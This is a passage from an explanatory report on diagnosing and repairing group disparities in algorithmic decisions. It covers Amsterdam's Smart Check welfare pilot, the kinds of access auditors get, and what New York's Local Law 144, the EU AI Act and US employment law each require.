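The contrast between the first two rows makes it harder to argue that the model simply copied the caseworkers' prejudices. The contrast could be an example of the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. If caseworkers had investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, those investigations would have found fewer problems, and a model trained on the results would have learned to flag Dutch applicants less often. Checking this would require the records of individual investigations, which data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists.

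The city chose a repair that doesn't depend on knowing the source. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label in the training data, whether the link came from bad labels, a skewed choice of whom to investigate, or a real difference in how often people made errors.

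When the city tested the retrained model on the earlier applications, the nationality gap had almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap for full-time parents had grown. In a comment later added to the Pulitzer Center article, a city spokesperson said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

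In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the register dates it from April to July.) This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than the city had hoped, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

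The mix of training cases probably explains part of the failure. More than half of them had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a model trained on them would tend to score new applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have reduced the excess flags, but finds the reversal between groups harder to explain.

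Chance may have played a part in the reversal. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a relative difference of 22%. The *z* statistic would be about 1.7, below the usual threshold for significance. If both rates were twice as high, *z* would be about 2.6. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. The standard for counting a flag as a mistake could also have changed, since city staff made that judgement and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation.

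The repair looked like a failure in a comparison where both the model and the applicants had changed. Running the original model on the pilot applications too would help separate the effects of these changes. Even that might not be conclusive, because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

### How much a repair can prove

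How strongly a successful repair supports a diagnosis depends on how likely the repair was to succeed if the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 50% chance that faulty labels cause its approval gap, and it reweights the data as Amsterdam did. If reweighting would close the gap 95% of the time when faulty labels are the cause and 90% when they aren't, success should raise the lender's confidence in the diagnosis only from 50% to 51%.

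Suppose the lender checks the suspect labels against bank statements, corrects only the wrong ones, and retrains the model. Suppose also that this would close the gap 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If the gap closes, the lender's confidence in the diagnosis should rise to 94%. If it doesn't, confidence should fall to 17%, because a failed correction is strong evidence against the diagnosis but doesn't refute it.

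In the sandbox experiments, requiring equalized odds was meant to make up for missing records, but it also largely recovered the best model when Akpinar and colleagues left the records in place and erased one feature for minority members with favourable outcomes. An engineer who believed that records were missing would have wrongly taken the repair's success as confirmation. An improvement can also come from changing something that was never at fault, as may have happened in the search for a fairer Upstart model.

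The second measurement can mislead too. In another demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues deleted some of one group's records and applied a standard fairness fix. When they tested the model, accuracy seemed to improve on the biased data but did not improve significantly on the original, complete data. Amsterdam could not make the latter check because it had no outcomes free of human judgement.

A correct diagnosis can likewise lead to a failed repair. With only 300 training records, the sandbox's repair often failed to produce the best model, even though it was designed for exactly that fault. In the earlier loan example with two overlapping faults, six applicants would still have been refused if only one fault had been repaired. Where two faults offset each other, as when wrong labels hid the effect of missing debts, correcting only one makes the disparity grow.

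An engineer can learn more from a repair by predicting its effect beforehand. In the loan table with five explanations, correcting the 100 late-logged labels should raise group B's approval rate from 40% to 50%. A rise to only 42% would narrow the gap but suggest that something else is involved. The engineer should run the old and new models on the same applicants, using outcomes from a source that doesn't share the suspected fault.

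A sham repair, like a placebo in a drug trial, would also help. The engineer could randomly pick 100 of group B's recorded defaulters from other branches, mark them as having repaid, and retrain the model. If this closes the gap as much as correcting the suspect branch's labels did, the improvement from that correction is weak evidence that the branch was to blame, because raising group B's recorded repayment rate anywhere would have had a similar effect.

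## What do auditors and the law need to know about the source?

An auditor can recommend pausing a system without knowing why it treats groups differently, but repairing it usually requires knowing the cause. Laws differ in how much investigation they require. New York City requires only output figures for hiring tools. The European Union will require developers to examine their data for bias, and US employment law generally requires people who sue over a disparity to identify the practice that caused it.

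### What each kind of access can rule out

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. *White-box access* lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *Outside-the-box access* covers related material beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

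White-box access to a model doesn't include the training data or the design records. An auditor with every weight in the invented lender's model could learn that it penalises customers of one branch, but not that the branch logged payments late. Design records may be more useful than the weights for finding the source of a disparity.

Many fairness auditors have less than black-box access, because they receive only a log of past decisions.

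| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions and outcomes | Chance, if the gap is large enough; a gap that comes only from pooling different jobs | Which stage is responsible |
| Queries to the model | That the model responds to group membership, or to a particular proxy, in the cases tested | Whether the features and labels are accurate |
| Model internals | That a separate filter or cut-off, applied after the score, creates the gap | Why the model learned what it did |
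| Training data and code | That a particular feature, processing step or training setting creates the gap, if changing it and retraining makes no difference | Errors that were in the data from the start |
| Design records and change logs | That a change created the gap, if the gap is older than the change | Whether the original choices were sound |
| An independent measure, such as bank statements | Errors in the label or feature it checks | Faults at other stages |

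These tests can wrongly clear a stage when two faults overlap.

Independent measures often come from someone other than the developer. In the health-care study, the decisive evidence came from a hospital's patient health records. So an auditor with everything the developer has could still be unable to tell whether the labels are right.

### How much access auditors should get

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. The auditor also can't study the system's components separately, and learns little about how to fix a problem. A developer that knows the test questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

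Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. They note that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who sees the data but not the model can't tell how the system will behave. Black-box queries test the model that people will face. They also expose few trade secrets, can be run before a system is released, and let auditors use the same test on different systems.

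The claim that results from querying a system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it behaves in practice is too strong. It holds only if the auditor gets the same version as the public and the developer can't recognise the auditor's queries.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cen and Alur mainly ask whether a system meets a standard, and queries are often good evidence of that. They accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. One of their own examples shows the value of also examining how a system was trained. Around 2017, Facebook trained part of its news feed to give emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have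 made Facebook justify or drop the weighting.

Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument about finding where a disparity came from, since an auditor needs data and design records to trace a problem to a dataset or a decision. But their paper reviews earlier research, much of it on deliberate attacks and on large language models, and doesn't measure how often auditors with more access find the right source.

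Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or data. Casper and colleagues describe several precedents and safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. An AI company could let auditors work in a secure room on its premises. It could also give them a mock model and mock data for writing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. A lender could use this second method to let an outsider retrain its model with the second-job column, without handing over any applicant's file.

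### New York City asks for ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public.

According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules require the auditor to report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may investigate further but doesn't have to. An auditor couldn't tell from the required figures alone whether a disparity came from a bad label, a skewed sample, or a real difference between applicants.

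The auditor must normally use records of past decisions, and can use test data, such as invented applications, only when there are too few records. The rules also forbid auditors from guessing a missing race or sex, so the analysis excludes applicants who didn't report theirs. The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process, so a gap that recruiters create after the software makes its recommendations could appear in one audit and not in another.

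The rules also don't assign the burden of proof. They call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify the test. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.83. If the auditor presumes that the tool treats the groups alike until the data show otherwise, the tool passes, because the gap could easily be chance (*z* = 1.4). If the auditor presumes that the true ratio is below 0.8 until the vendor shows otherwise, the tool fails, because 200 applicants are too few to show that the ratio is at least 0.8. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption, which determines who loses when there is too little evidence.

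Compliance appears to be poor. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues that found only 5% of covered employers had publicly posted an audit report. Outsiders often can't tell which employers use such software, so some of the other 95% may have had nothing to audit. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing ratios. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it.

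### The European Union asks about the data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers earlier stages of the pipeline. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit, and places duties on *providers*, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Providers must have procedures covering their design choices, where their data come from, how staff label and clean the data, and what the data are supposed to measure. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes this duty to evaluate datasets as new.

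Asking what the data are supposed to measure is a good way to find faulty labels, such as past spending used in place of medical need. But the article doesn't require a provider to trace a measured disparity to a stage of the pipeline, or to check its labels against an independent measure. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the paper that proposes data bias profiles, criticizes regulation for leaving the practical method of detecting bias "completely undefined". A provider that examines only its datasets could also miss a disparity that begins later, for example when an employer sets the cut-off for interviews.

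Providers don't have to comply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted on 8 July 2026, set the compliance date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

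The rules will not cover a system on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without Article 10 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

To look for racial bias, a provider generally needs data on people's race, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, and to providers of other AI systems. Its stated reason for including deployers is that their actions can also cause bias.

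The permission comes with conditions that make outside audits harder. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so a provider can compare its results by ethnicity but can't pass the ethnicity records to an independent auditor. The auditor might get around this by having the provider run the audit code. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people in the dataset, but it may prevent a later auditor from repeating the test.

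### US employment law asks for a particular practice

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against employment discrimination, allows two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

Since Congress amended the law in 1991, a person who claims disparate impact has generally had to show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. If the claimant shows that the elements of the decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. It doesn't have to justify the practice if it can show that the practice doesn't cause the disparity,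 so evidence about the source can help either side.

The statute doesn't specify how finely to divide a machine learning pipeline. If a claimant challenges the use of the software as a whole, a gap in its recommendations could be enough evidence. A claimant who challenges the choice of target would need evidence of what the software would have recommended with a different target. If recruiters choose from a list the software produces, the final hiring figures don't show whether the software or the recruiters caused any gap.

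Faults that interact, such as the lender's overlapping label and income errors, probably don't qualify for the exception just because they interact, since an engineer can still test each repair separately. The case is harder when an employer kept no record of what its software recommended. With those records, someone could have separated the software's effect from the recruiters', and it would seem perverse to let the employer benefit from not keeping them.

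Federal enforcement of these rules has weakened. In April 2025, the president signed an executive order directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Neither repeals the statute, and people can still bring their own lawsuits. But a federal agency is less likely to gather evidence for them, which makes the rule about particular practices harder to satisfy.

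### Keeping the evidence

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. Managers choosing whom to hire may lie about their reasons or not know them. But when an organisation trains an algorithm, someone has to specify what it should predict and which data it should use. If the organisation keeps the data, the code and the model, experts can examine those choices and test alternatives.

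In one example, a real estate company hires fewer women than men. If it hires without an algorithm, the company says it values work experience, the claimant says this is an excuse, and the court has little evidence to decide who is right. If it uses an algorithm, experts discover that the company trained it to predict sales in an employee's first year. They retrain it to predict sales over two years and find that the disparity disappears, with little effect on the company's total sales. This shows that the disparity came from the choice to predict first-year sales, and the small effect on total sales makes that choice hard to defend.

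Other records can help show intent. Suppose a company says it chose to predict punctuality because it values that most in its staff. If years of performance reviews and promotions show that it cared about something else, the explanation looks like a pretext.

Kleinberg and colleagues claim that any discrimination by a screening algorithm comes from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs or the training procedure, which for them includes the training sample. They suggest two ways to detect tampering with the training. Outsiders can train their own model on the same inputs and outcome and check whether it predicts much better than the company's. Outsiders can also run the company's training code on invented data in which, say, Black applicants are more productive than white applicants. If the resulting model still strongly favours white applicants, the code may contain something hidden.

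The argument is strong for choices that someone wrote down but weaker for facts that nobody recorded correctly. Even if the lender kept a perfect archive of its training, experts who reran it would reproduce the late-logging branch's 100 false defaults every time. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar case. A manager who feels threatened by competent women hires only those who did badly in interviews, so a model trained on the people hired will underestimate women. The archive would contain those women's records but not the interviews, so experts could easily mistake the effect of the manager's prejudice for a real difference between men and women.

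An archive should therefore include more than the final training file. The lender would need the branches' original payment logs, the code for each processing step, the features it considered and rejected, and every version of the model with its cut-off. It would also need a log of every decision, including the people the software filtered out and the cases where staff overruled it. Without these records, even a cooperative organisation may be unable to answer an auditor's questions. Amsterdam, for example, could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

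Keeping these records could be expensive, particularly for systems such as web search that take in new data constantly. Kleinberg and colleagues respond that governments have imposed large record-keeping costs before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. This shows that record-keeping on a large scale is feasible, but not that it is worthwhile for every algorithm. A requirement limited to decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care would be easier to justify.

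### When the vendor and the user each hold part of the evidence

An archive is less useful if no one can see all of it. Suppose an employer buys a hiring model. The vendor has the training data, the code and the scores, while the employer knows who was hired and how well they did the job. To find out whether men and women with the same score perform equally well, someone has to combine the two sets of records. Until then, both companies can truthfully say they have found no fault. Missing evidence of this kind limited both the Barcelona audit and the pymetrics study.

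Vendors have a commercial reason to keep an algorithm's details secret, since publishing them could reduce its value. Kleinberg and colleagues add that public agencies often lack the expertise to build or maintain these systems, so they depend on the vendor. An agency that can't afford updates may keep using a model trained on data from conditions that no longer exist. The agency then makes decisions with an outdated model, while the vendor may hold the evidence that it is outdated.

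Contracts can solve part of this. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. A customer should ask for these before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. Contracts should also say who keeps a record of the people the software rejects, because both sides may otherwise lack a reason to keep one.

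Under the amended EU rules, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out that kind of use. An employer that simply buys a finished hiring tool is in neither position, so these two rules don't give it a right to see how the tool works.

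Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also ask the authority that supervises AI products for documentation kept under the Act. That authority must request it from the provider or the deployer where necessary. This could bring the provider's and the deployer's records together, but only if those records exist, and a description of the training data is not enough to retrain a model.

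### When an output audit is enough

Auditors have good reason to begin with an output audit. It takes little work once there is a log of decisions that records people's group membership, and an outsider who can submit test applications may not need the organisation's cooperation.

A measured disparity can also be enough to justify stopping use of a tool. Suppose an auditor finds a large gap in a hiring tool's recommendations and thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault is wrongly rejecting 20 people a week. If finding the cause takes ten weeks, using the tool in the meantime would wrongly reject an expected 100 people. The employer should pause it if recruiters can do the work with less harm. Recruiters have biases too, but the employer can compare them with the tool without knowing what is wrong with either. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot without first establishing the cause.

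An organisation choosing between two finished products that predict about equally well for the same applicants has reason to prefer the one with a much smaller disparity, whatever the cause. Regular output audits can also show that a disparity has changed since the last update, which helps engineers decide where to look for the cause.

When different causes call for different repairs, as in the loan table with five explanations, choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. Title VII forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and a hiring model's score may well count as such a test. A US employer therefore usually can't just lower the cut-off for one group until the impact ratio looks acceptable. It has to change something earlier, such as the target, the features or the data, and needs to know which change will work.

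The cause also matters in deciding who should pay for the harm. If the vendor's training data were wrong, the employer may have a claim against the vendor, but not if the employer supplied bad records or set the cut-off itself. Compensating people individually also requires knowing who was harmed. A lender that finds the branch that logged payments late can identify the 100 customers whose payments the branch misrecorded and reconsider their applications, but it could not identify them from approval rates alone.
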